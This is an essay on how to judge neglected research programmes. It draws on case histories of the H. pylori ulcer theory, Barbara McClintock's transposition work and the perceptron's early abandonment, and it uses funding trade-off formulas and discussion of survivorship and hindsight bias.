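# Neglected research programmes that were later vindicated, and how to judge one now

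## The decision to be made about a neglected research programme

A research programme is a line of work held together over years by shared core assumptions and methods. It is neglected when it gets little money, few posts or little publication compared with rivals working on the same problem. It is vindicated if the field later accepts it because its central claim or method turned out to work.

Neural networks, the kind of computer program behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), are the best-known case of neglect followed by vindication. Medicines based on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins, are another case. Cold fusion (the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse in a laboratory cell near room temperature) and parapsychology (the experimental study of telepathy and similar claimed abilities) are still outside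 the mainstream after decades.

People have to decide about neglected research programmes before anyone knows how they will turn out. A foundation receives an application for work that most experts ignore, a reviewer has to grade it, and a young researcher wonders whether to spend ten years on such work. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026), a survey of philosophical work on choosing research, distinguishes what is worth pursuing for a scientific community from what is worth pursuing for one person with a particular training and laboratory. A reviewer can sensibly recommend funding work that he or she would never take up.

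One such decision today is whether to give more support to alignment theory. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Some research on it, called prosaic alignment, assumes that advanced AI will come from roughly today's machine-learning methods. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual work on the problem, and includes agent foundations, the study of idealised agents, their reasoning and their goals. It is hard to tell from alignment theory's results so far whether it deserves more support, so the history of other programmes is relevant.

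A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Connectionism is the programme of building intelligence from neural networks. Its rival, symbolic AI, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". An AI winter is a period when AI, or one branch of it, loses much of its funding and attracts much less interest.

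### Backing an idea without believing it

Pursuing an idea means working on it because it looks promising, without yet accepting it as true. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuit from acceptance in 1977 to address an old puzzle. An established theory nearly always has more evidence behind it than a new one, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could ever collect the evidence it needs. Fischer gives the example of stomach ulcers. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause them, much of the research at the time favoured the rival theory that acid was the cause. It was reasonable to work on the bacterial theory, though accepting it would have been premature.

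This makes it easier to justify backing a neglected programme, but leaves open what counts as promise. Laudan advised pursuing whichever line of work is solving new problems fastest. A new idea has no record to judge by, and a neglected programme's record is misleading because the rate of progress depends partly on how many people are working on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which attracted intensive work after 1915, stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived. A funder who applied Laudan's test in 1940 would have rejected it.

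### Starving and feeding

A backer can mistakenly withhold money from a programme that would have succeeded, or fund one that never will. The philosopher of science Gillies argues in *Why Research Assessment Exercises Are a Bad Thing* (2006) that the first mistake does far more harm, and that Britain's system for grading university research addressed only the second.

The most striking case is that of Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant at Vienna's maternity hospital in the 1840s. Between 1841 and 1846 the death rate was 9.92% in the clinic where medical students trained and 3.88% in the clinic where midwives trained. Semmelweis suspected that doctors and students were carrying particles from corpses on their hands. From May 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in disinfectant before examining patients, and in 1848 the two rates were 1.27% and 1.30%. The great majority of the profession still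 rejected his theory. Antiseptic methods became widespread only by the mid-1880s, and Gillies estimates that the early rejection led to thousands of deaths.

Cancelling the wrong programme can be worse than funding one that fails. Suppose four programmes are attacking one problem and only the third can solve it. If a funder cancels the third to save money, the problem goes unsolved and everything spent on the other three is wasted too. If the funder instead keeps all four and adds a fifth that fails, it spends somewhat more, but the problem still gets solved.

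Starving a programme of support can also be hard to reverse. Fischer notes that when results are a long way off, researchers drift away, and below some level of interest the programme ends. Its results may then never arrive. Particle physicists have a similar worry, because it is unclear what experiments the next generation would train on without a successor to the present large collider.

These are good reasons to take starving seriously, but they don't justify a general rule for funding outsiders. The invented case stipulates that one programme works, and a real funder has no such assurance. Gillies concedes that scientists who reject the reigning view are usually cranks, yet concludes that every research school and approach should get at least some money. *Selecting applications for funding* (Gillies 2014) later made a more practical proposal, which is to check that applicants have the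 training to do research in the field and then choose among them by lot. The check would keep out unqualified applicants, but it would do less about trained people who spend decades on something that does not work, such as those in three of the programmes in the invented case.

The trade-off can be written down. Let V be the value of success, C the cost of backing the programme (including whatever else the money would have bought) and p the chance, as judged beforehand, that backing it leads to success. Starving a programme that would have succeeded loses V − C. Feeding one that never will loses C. Backing is the better bet on average when

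p(V − C) > (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p > C/V.

If success would be worth a hundred times what a research programme costs, anything better than a 1% chance of success is enough to justify funding it. Some funders reason this way. *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of method by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, treats a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, said it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail".

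The formula's weakness is that anyone can write down a very large V. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates err more often towards optimism than pessimism, and counts this, along with the real costs of failed bets, as a practical reason to favour safer grants. Fischer discusses a similar formula, expected gain in knowledge minus cost, and warns that calculating it would require gains and costs in the same unit and a full list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Nobody has these for basic research. The formula is still useful for easy comparisons, such as choosing the cheaper of two programmes with equal prospects, and for showing that the disagreement is usually over p.

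Some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate p in advance. Jamie Shaw argued in 2022 that where no practical need sets a deadline, funders may as well treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed. He cites studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, measured by citations, for example. He reads them as showing that the scores have some predictive value for periods under five years and none beyond that. Fischer disputes the claim that basic research has no deadlines, but agrees that its success is harder to predict. This matters for neglected programmes, which have often needed much longer than five years. It seems realistic to hope that careful questions will improve the odds somewhat, but no more than that.

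Neglect is weak evidence for or against a research programme. Funders looking for overlooked opportunities favour neglected programmes, because a well-supported idea with obvious appeal has probably been funded already. But Open Philanthropy warned that a funder who backs exciting projects on a superficial understanding, and only where other funders are absent, risks choosing those that others declined "for good reasons".

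### Why famous vindications mislead

Anyone defending an unpopular programme can point to Semmelweis or the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege's 1879 book contains the core of modern logic, yet five of its six reviews were dismissive. Such examples show that experts can be badly wrong. But they are little help in estimating how often an ignored programme is right, because most of the ignored programmes that failed have been forgotten.

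Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, has described the same problem in business. Firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms land in the middle. The firms that did badly close or change course, and it becomes hard to find out what they tried. Stanford GSB (2004), in an account of his work, explained that someone who looks only at the successes will therefore associate risk with success, even though the same strategies also led to disaster. The record of scientific outsiders is filtered in a similar way. If ninety-five of every hundred ignored programmes fail and disappear from the textbooks (the figure is invented), a student of the textbooks will read only about the five that were right.

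Funders' own histories have this problem too. Open Philanthropy supported its case for risky grants with the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work behind the contraceptive pill. It conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias was possible and that it was unclear how many failures there were for each success, but replied that the examples did not come from a huge pool. That reply has some force for major philanthropists, who are few, but much less for unorthodox scientists. A better remedy is to record the misses. Coefficient Giving now lists several of its own, including work on gene drives against malaria that has advanced the science but has yet to save lives.

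Hindsight also distorts judgement, even when the sample is complete. Once people know how a piece of research came out, they tend to think the result was predictable. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found this in three experiments in 1977, and found that the effect shrank when they made people consider how the research could have gone differently. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists one replication, from 2021. It had 608 participants and found the effect again, with a moderate average size of 0.40 standard deviations. Results are more mixed for Fischhoff's earlier experiment of 1975, on judgements under uncertainty. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of it and two failures, one of them from 2025. So the bias probably affects judgements about science, though its size is uncertain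 and may depend on how researchers ask the question.

To guard against hindsight, this report judges each programme at a stated date, using only the evidence available then. An assessment of Semmelweis's work in 1848 can count the fall in deaths after hand-washing, but not the later discovery of the responsible bacteria. It also has to include his mistake of blaming decaying organic matter in general. Similarly, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift offered a single explanation in the early twentieth century for matching coastlines and for similar fossils on separate continents. According to an analysis that Fischer reports, this made the theory worth pursuing well before geologists had grounds to accept it.

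Under this rule, a refusal can be reasonable and still turn out to be a mistake, and a grant can succeed through luck. The rule does not remove hindsight entirely, because whoever picks the date and assembles the evidence already knows how the programme turned out. It therefore helps to judge the same programme at several dates, including some when it looked bad.

### The questions to ask

Philosophers have proposed many general signs that a research programme is promising, such as a fruitful analogy or a good experimental strategy. Fischer finds them too abstract to settle which programme to choose. The questions below are narrower, and each comes with at least one historical case that shows how to answer it or how people got it wrong.

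1. Was the neglect real? Supporters of a programme often remember more hardship than the budgets show, and the comparison has to be with rivals working on the same problem.
2. Why did people abandon the programme? A proof that a method cannot work is a much better reason than a change of fashion, and the two are easy to confuse later, as with the perceptron, an early neural network.
3. Is it progressing? The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes predict new facts, some of which scientists then confirm, and degenerating if its changes only accommodate results already known.
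4. Is a tool missing? A sound idea can stall for want of an enabling technology, meaning an instrument, method, material or dataset without which it cannot show what it can do.
5. What do reviewers' refusals show? They may reflect a flaw in the work, or only a preference for familiar approaches.
6. Does the effect survive better experiments? If a claimed effect shrinks each time the controls improve, the likeliest explanation is that it was never there.
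7. What are the odds? The answer starts from the base rate, the share of all comparable programmes, remembered or forgotten, that turned out right.

The order of the questions organises the historical record. A backer short of time might reasonably start elsewhere, for instance with the sixth question when the whole case rests on one laboratory result. Nobody has validated the list as a procedure, which would mean applying it to many programmes and then waiting, probably for decades, to see which worked.

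## Checking whether a programme was really neglected

Claims of neglect usually rest on anecdotes, such as a rejected paper or a hostile audience. A better check is to count the programme's research money, posts, papers and citations in a given year and compare each count with those of rival programmes on the same problem. If one theory of a disease had 5 papers in a year when its rivals had 500, its share was about 1% (the figures are invented). A backer could learn very little from the 5 papers alone, since every new idea starts with a few people and no budget.

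The counts should stay separate because they can disagree. A hospital may fund research from its general budget, which grant databases don't list. Citations lag behind papers, and a critic's citation counts as much as a supporter's. It also matters which countries and disciplines the counts cover. A survey of computer science alone would miss the neural-network research that continued in psychology, and a list of rejected grant applications would miss the public money that reached messenger RNA research.

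### Helicobacter pylori, year by year

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. They affect up to a tenth of people, and the main cause is infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, the Australian doctors who discovered this, are now standard examples of ostracised scientists. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, wrote that other doctors at first "widely ridiculed" the discovery. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, described a medical elite that did not want to hear it was wrong.

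The philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) recounts in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that in June 1979 Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed curved bacteria on a sample of inflamed stomach lining. Most doctors believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) recalled that colleagues could not see the bacteria at first and then doubted that they mattered. He kept looking and eventually found them in about a third of stomach samples. He had published nothing about them when Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, joined him in 1981.

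Between April and June 1982 the two men and their colleagues collected samples from 100 patients who were having an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach through a flexible tube. After about thirty failures, the laboratory grew the bacteria for the first time when staff left a culture in the incubator for five days over Easter, instead of throwing it away after 48 hours as they had with the others. The statistical results, which arrived in October, showed that all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacteria.

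In January 1983 Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which rejected it while accepting 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting. *The Lancet* published separate letters from Warren and Marshall that year. In his letter, Marshall asked, among other things, whether the bacteria caused disease or merely lived in damaged tissue. He also presented the results at a workshop in Brussels, where researchers from several countries took an interest in them.

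*The Lancet*'s editors wanted to publish the full paper in 1984 but, according to Warren, could not find reviewers who believed it. Martin Skirrow, who had chaired the Brussels meeting, had the work repeated in his own laboratory, got similar results and told the journal. It published the paper unaltered that year. Marshall and Warren conceded in the paper that such a study could not prove cause and effect, but they called a link with ulcers probable.

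Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria, in July 1984 according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer, although Kao and the title of Weintraub's article both say he developed one.

Stronger evidence came from treatment trials. Starting in April 1985, the Perth group studied 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Each patient received either an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound that inhibits the bacteria, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of patients without detectable bacteria and 61% of those still infected. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 21% of the patients without the infection and 84% of those who still had it.

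These results, published in 1988, were not conclusive. The researchers assigned treatments at random, but the percentages compare patients whose infection cleared with patients whose infection didn't, and those groups were not random. Critics also suggested that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way. An Austrian team addressed that objection in 1993 by giving antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers came back in 2% of patients who took antibiotics with ranitidine, an acid-reducing drug, and in 85% of those who took ranitidine alone.

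In February 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The Nobel Assembly (2005) awarded Marshall and Warren the prize in medicine eleven years later.

### How much of the delay was resistance

Ten years passed between the *Lancet* paper and the NIH statement. Kimball Atwood, a doctor who writes about medical evidence, argued in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* that good data supported the acid theory. Reducing or neutralising acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% with a placebo. The ulcers usually returned when patients stopped treatment, but healed again with more treatment.

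Clearing the infection therefore healed about as many ulcers as the existing drugs did. Its advantage was that the ulcers didn't come back, which takes a long trial to show. The Perth trial ran until August 1987. A team in Houston treated patients between 1988 and 1990, followed them for up to two years and published in 1992. The NIH panel met soon after the Austrian trial had answered the objection about bismuth. Semmelweis's profession, by contrast, took more than thirty years to accept his view.

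Thagard (1997) called the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager" in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*. He reported that even gastroenterologists interested in the theory disliked hearing it pushed at conferences before anyone had done careful experiments. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Marshall called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

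Marshall's theory also met real resistance, though this varied by discipline. Many gastroenterologists thought it preposterous, while microbiologists, who had no stake in the acid theory, soon began finding the bacteria in their own patients' samples. Some researchers set out to refute Marshall and ended up confirming his claims, so his theory was at least getting attention.

The four counts give a mixed picture:

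| Measure | What happened with *H. pylori* | What a full comparison would need |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The first studies used hospital resources. Australia's medical research council, the hospital and two companies funded the 1985 trial. US and Canadian agencies were slow to see the subject's importance. | Spending on acid research in each country in the same years |
| Posts | Marshall was a trainee in 1981 and a research fellow at the University of Virginia in 1986. | Posts for acid researchers of similar experience |
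| Papers | Researchers had published well over 100 by 1989, and more than 3,000 by about 1997. | Papers on acid and ulcers in the same years |
| Citations | Researchers took up the 1984 paper quickly, but that is not a citation count. | Yearly citations, with critical ones separated out |

The claim of neglect is most plausible for funding. According to Thagard, researchers paid for many early experiments with money diverted from other projects. Drug companies had little reason to pay for trials of antibiotics to which none of them held exclusive rights, although Thagard found no sign that they opposed the theory. Marshall's own work, however, does not seem to have been short of money. The Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist* dates his partnership with the American company Procter & Gamble to 1985, only a year after the *Lancet* paper.

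The case for neglect is better before 1979. Researchers had seen bacteria in stomachs since the 1890s, and two British doctors reported them alongside ulcers in 1975 but failed to grow them. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how researchers prematurely abandoned the bacterial theory in the mid-twentieth century. Historians usually blame a large study by a gastroenterologist named Palmer, which suggested that the human stomach contained no bacteria. To examine that explanation, Radomski and colleagues used digital text analysis on research about the causes of ulcers published in the decade before Palmer's study. This is a good way to investigate neglect because it relies on what people wrote at the time, not on what they remembered after the prize.

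### Barbara McClintock and the two claims

In the 1940s the American geneticist Barbara McClintock discovered transposition, the movement of some genetic elements to new positions on the chromosomes, in maize. In the popular account, nobody believed her until molecular biologists rediscovered transposition in the 1970s.

The dates of McClintock's honours seem to fit the claim that her work was neglected. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), evidence of mobile DNA in bacteria began to accumulate in the late 1960s. She received the National Medal of Science in 1970 and an unshared Nobel Prize in 1983, almost forty years after her discovery.

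The historian Nathaniel Comfort, in *The Real Point is Control*, compared the popular account with archives, interviews and published papers and found it wrong. Maize and bacterial geneticists accepted transposition immediately. Maize geneticists confirmed it repeatedly in the early 1950s and regarded it as a classic discovery by the end of the decade.

Colleagues did doubt McClintock's larger theory. She called the mobile elements "controlling elements" and believed they regulated other genes as an organism developed. Comfort explains in *The Tangled Field*, his book on her work, that she failed to persuade others that this was the key to development.

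Their doubts have held up fairly well. In 1961 the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod published the operon model, which explains how bacteria switch groups of genes on and off. McClintock promptly wrote an article on the parallels with maize, and for a time she used the French team's terms for her own elements. But Comfort (2001), in *From controlling elements to transposons*, found that her work had not influenced Jacob and Monod's. She was right that some parts of the genome control others, and mobile elements turned out to make up about half of the human genome. But the usual switches stay in place beside the genes they control, according to the popular science site Massive Science.

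The Nobel committee honoured McClintock "for her discovery of mobile genetic elements" (quoted in Wu, 2024, *Controlling systems and controlling legacies*). Her colleagues had accepted this claim in the 1950s. The prize probably came late more because the discovery seemed unimportant than because biologists doubted it. Until they found mobile DNA in many other organisms, they could accept transposition in maize without thinking it mattered much elsewhere.

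McClintock's case is a reason to split a programme into its claims before asking whether anyone neglected it. Otherwise, her supporters could use the success of transposition to argue that critics of her control theory were wrong. Acceptance is also different from financial support. Comfort's evidence concerns what other geneticists believed, so anyone who says that McClintock's laboratory was underfunded would still need to show its budgets.

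### Signs of an inflated story

Much of what people repeat about neglect comes from the scientists who were later vindicated. A 2002 review in American Scientist describes how Comfort's book tried to reveal McClintock's own active part in creating "the McClintock myth". Prizes can also change how people read a scientist's life. In *Pot-holes Everywhere* (2018), Evelyn Fox Keller described how the reception of her biography of McClintock changed after McClintock won the Nobel Prize.

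A winner's testimony is still useful. In his lecture, Warren describes the trouble with reviewers, but he also says that the editors wanted to publish the paper and that it appeared quickly once Skirrow had repeated the work.

A backer should also be suspicious of an account that describes insults and rejections at length but gives no funding figures. Well-funded laboratories get papers rejected too. An applicant asking for money should be able to show how much funding the programme and its rivals have each received.

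Ordinary delay is easily mistaken for suppression. One check is to ask what a sceptic could have read at each date. In 1980 there was no paper by Warren, in 1984 there was a correlation in 100 patients, and in 1988 there was a trial with a serious gap. Another check is to subtract the time taken by the necessary experiments. The NIH statement came a little over eleven years after Marshall's first statistics, and trials account for about eight of those years. But this subtraction understates any neglect, because trials also start late and run one after another when money is short.

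### What slow acceptance costs

Even a reasonable delay can do great harm. Ulcers were common, and Weintraub describes patients who bled to death or had much of their stomach removed while Marshall believed he had a simple treatment. Some of the delay was unreasonable. In 1996, two years after the NIH statement, many doctors were still prescribing only acid-reducing drugs, and some patients had to tell their doctors about the antibiotics.

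The career of John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, suffered most. He decided in 1958 that ulcers were an infection and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities refused to approve the medicine, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren published.

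Atwood thinks that Lykoudis was treated unfairly, but also that he looked very much like a quack. Lykoudis claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients, yet his surviving notes do not record how each one fared. He never saw or grew the bacteria. Other doctors had good reasons to be wary of someone who blamed an unidentified germ. Early in the twentieth century, for example, some psychiatrists decided that mouth bacteria caused insanity and removed patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons as a cure.

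These are much stronger reasons for refusing to approve the medicine than for refusing to test it, because an idea can be worth pursuing before there is enough evidence to accept it. In 1967 Lykoudis asked the Greek health minister for a trial in a state hospital, run by eminent professors, with 50 patients on his medicine and 50 on the usual treatment. The minister's side turned him down. The Perth trial, which began eighteen years later, also had 100 patients.

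## Finding out why a programme was abandoned: the perceptron, 1957 to 1973

Historians usually blame a single study for the early abandonment of the bacterial theory of ulcers. People often tell a similar story about neural networks, in which the cause was a single book, *Perceptrons*, published in 1969 by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In this story, they proved that neural networks could not work, and funders and researchers dropped the subject until the 1980s.

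The book's theorems are correct, but they cover only one kind of network, and two of the three main groups building such machines had stopped by about 1966. For his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people on both sides and followed those groups year by year.

### How the perceptron worked

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wrote his first report on the perceptron in 1957. Its basic part was a threshold unit. Each input v is either on (1) or off (0) and has an adjustable weight w. The unit fires, meaning that it outputs 1, if the weighted inputs add up to at least a threshold θ:

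output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

To train the unit, someone shows it an example and compares its output o with the correct answer t. If the two agree, nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the weight of every active input goes up by a small step η. If it fired when it should have stayed silent, those weights go down by the same step. In one line:

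change in wᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ.

The threshold moves in the opposite direction, rising after a false alarm and falling after a miss.

A unit with two inputs can learn "or", which means firing when at least one input is on. Both weights and the threshold start at 0 and change in steps of 1. Each round goes through the four cases in order: neither input on, only the second, only the first, both. The unit makes five mistakes in the first three rounds and none in the fourth, ending with both weights and the threshold at 1.

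In 1960 Rosenblatt published the perceptron convergence theorem. If some setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, and each example keeps coming back, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Minsky later said he had not believed this at first.

A short proof treats the threshold as one more weight, on an input that is always on. Let u be a correct set of weights, scaled to length 1, that gets every example right by a margin of at least γ, and let R be the length of the longest input. Start the unit's weights, w, at zero, and let η be 1. Each correction increases the overlap between w and u (their dot product) by at least γ. It increases the squared length of w by at most R², because corrections happen only when w gets an example wrong. After k corrections, the overlap is therefore at least kγ and the length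 of w is at most R√k. The overlap cannot exceed the length of w, because u has length 1, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ R²/γ².

The theorem applies only if a correct setting exists, and even then the number of corrections can be enormous when the margin is tiny.

Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I, the first important machine of this kind, at the end of the 1950s. It had 400 light sensors (its "retina"), 512 intermediate "association units", and eight output units. Fixed wires, placed mostly at random, connected the sensors to the association units, with at most 40 wires to each unit. Training changed only the connections from the association units to the outputs. Each adjustable weight was an electrical control turned by its own motor, so the machine filled a room.

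### What Rosenblatt and the press promised

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid for the project and announced it at a press conference in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces a headline the newspaper ran a few days later, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

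The demonstration was much more modest. An ordinary IBM computer simulated a perceptron, which correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or right of a field. According to Olazaran, it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size scattered over the field, because a perceptron grouped pictures by how many retina points they shared, not by shape. Rosenblatt admitted this limitation in print in 1958, and in 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

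Rosenblatt's critics held such claims against him, with some justification, but exaggeration was common on the winning side too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied saying it. Extravagant publicity is a reason to check a programme's results more carefully, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two programmes that both have it.

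### What one layer cannot do

Exclusive-or is the standard example of the perceptron's limits. A unit with two inputs has to fire when exactly one of them is on. This requires four things:

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so θ > 0.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- With only the second on, it must fire, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

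Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions and training cannot succeed.

Two extra units between the inputs and the output, now called hidden units, solve the problem. Each adds the two inputs with weights of 1. Unit A fires if the sum is at least 1, and unit B fires if it is at least 2. The output unit subtracts B from A and fires if the result is at least 1.

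| Inputs on | Unit A | Unit B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neural-network researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks long before 1969. In a 1961 review of the field, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example of a function that such networks cannot compute. He noted that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

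The Mark I already had a layer of association units in front of its adjustable weights, so one well-placed association unit could have dealt with exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert therefore had to prove something harder. They investigated how many retina points an association unit must connect to for the machine to recognise a given property of a picture. They considered a perceptron interesting only if each association unit did something simple with a small part of the picture.

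One property they studied was parity, whether the number of active points is odd or even, which is exclusive-or extended to many inputs. They proved that to compute parity, at least one association unit must connect to every point on the retina. On the Mark I, that would have meant 400 wires to a unit built for 40.

Another was connectedness, meaning whether all the active points belong to a single figure. They proved that the number of points an association unit needs to be connected to grows without limit as the retina gets larger. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would need many hundreds of connections.

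The proof is simplest when each association unit can cover only a small circle of the retina. It uses a long figure in two pieces, which the perceptron should classify as unconnected. Changing the left end alone joins the pieces, and so does changing the right end alone, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. If T is the weighted sum for the original figure, and the left and right changes add a and b to it, then the perceptron must have T < θ, T + a ≥ θ and T + b ≥ θ. No association unit covers both ends, so making both changes gives a sum of T + a + b. Since a must be positive, this sum is also above θ, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected, which is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or.

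An ordinary computer can check connectedness with a short program. The program starts at one black point, marks all the black points it can reach from there, and looks for any left over. Minsky and Papert used this contrast with the perceptron to suggest that symbolic methods were the better choice.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of a model of human vision, which is what Rosenblatt wanted, but it is less useful to an engineer who needs a machine to tell one object from two. Rosenblatt himself had called separating a figure from its background one of the "most baffling" obstacles to progress.

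Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called the question an important research problem, and accepted that someone might still find a powerful convergence theorem. Readers who remembered the book as a refutation of neural networks in general had confused this opinion with the theorems.

### The method nobody had

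Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford University, and his student Marcian Hoff published a different training rule in 1960. Their unit, the adaline, also fired at a threshold, but they measured the error before the threshold, on the weighted sum s:

change in wᵢ = η(t − s)vᵢ.

A unit with a large error therefore got a larger correction than one with a small error. The rule works because the sum changes smoothly as the weights change, so the size and direction of the error show how to reduce it.

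The method fails when the network has a hidden layer, because the examples specify what the output should be but not what each hidden unit should do. All-or-nothing units also make this very difficult to work out. A slight change to a hidden unit's weight usually leaves the unit's output, and therefore the network's error, unchanged. Occasionally the output flips from 0 to 1 and the error jumps. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps, so it gives no direction for improvement. Backpropagation, which later solved the problem, generalised the Widrow–Hoff rule and used units with smooth outputs. Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, a personal site with essays on this history, lists the assumption that neurons fire in discrete spikes among the reasons why researchers resisted backpropagation for twenty years.

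Widrow's group made some progress. Their madaline passed the inputs to several adalines and took a majority vote. When the vote was wrong, they corrected the adaline whose output would flip with the smallest change. This worked because the second layer was fixed and they knew what it did. They also tried a procedure for two adjustable layers, and in 1962 Widrow reported success with a tiny network of three adalines feeding a fourth. But the procedure had no guarantee like the one for a single layer, and they never found a general rule. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," Widrow told Olazaran almost thirty years later.

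Meanwhile the Widrow–Hoff rule was succeeding outside neural networks. By about 1965 the group was using it to make antennas that automatically became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used similar adaptive filters to correct distortion and cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow moved to this work and stopped working on neural networks. Part of the programme had become standard engineering under another name, although one could still call his move a failure of the programme. After neurons went out of fashion, "adaline" came to stand for "adaptive linear element" instead of "adaptive linear neuron".

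Another group, led by Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), began after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959 to look for engineers who could build smaller adjustable weights. The US Army funded the group from 1960. Its machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights made from magnetic cores, the most of any early neural-network machine. In one test it had to sort 75 images of military map symbols into 15 classes. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the projector broke. Those errors were on the images it had trained on, and performance on new images is normally worse.

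The SRI researchers ran into the same obstacle as Widrow. Nils Nilsson, the group's theorist, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed for training all the layers of such a machine. Their Army contract ended in January 1966. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and then built a mobile robot called Shakey, which planned its actions from an explicit model of the room around it. Many years later, Nilsson again told Discover magazine that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train several layers.

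Rosenblatt, who had moved to Cornell University in 1959, continued the programme. In his 1962 book he had listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network efficiently. He had also studied networks with feedback and connections within a layer. In the later 1960s he could not get money for a large project, although Olazaran found it hard to establish exactly when his support shrank. He died in a sailing accident on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday, which left the programme without its best-known defender.

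### Navy money and ARPA money

The Navy was Rosenblatt's main backer and probably his only one. A former official of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that the office rarely supported big projects and preferred small grants that got important scientists started.

Symbolic AI had a much richer funder, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Department of Defense. The historian James Fleck, cited by Olazaran, estimated that ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated the money on MIT, Stanford University and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Minsky worked at MIT, and the other leaders of symbolic AI also worked at these three universities.

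These facts make it very likely that symbolic AI was far better funded, but measuring the gap would require yearly dollar totals for both programmes, including the Army's spending on Minos.

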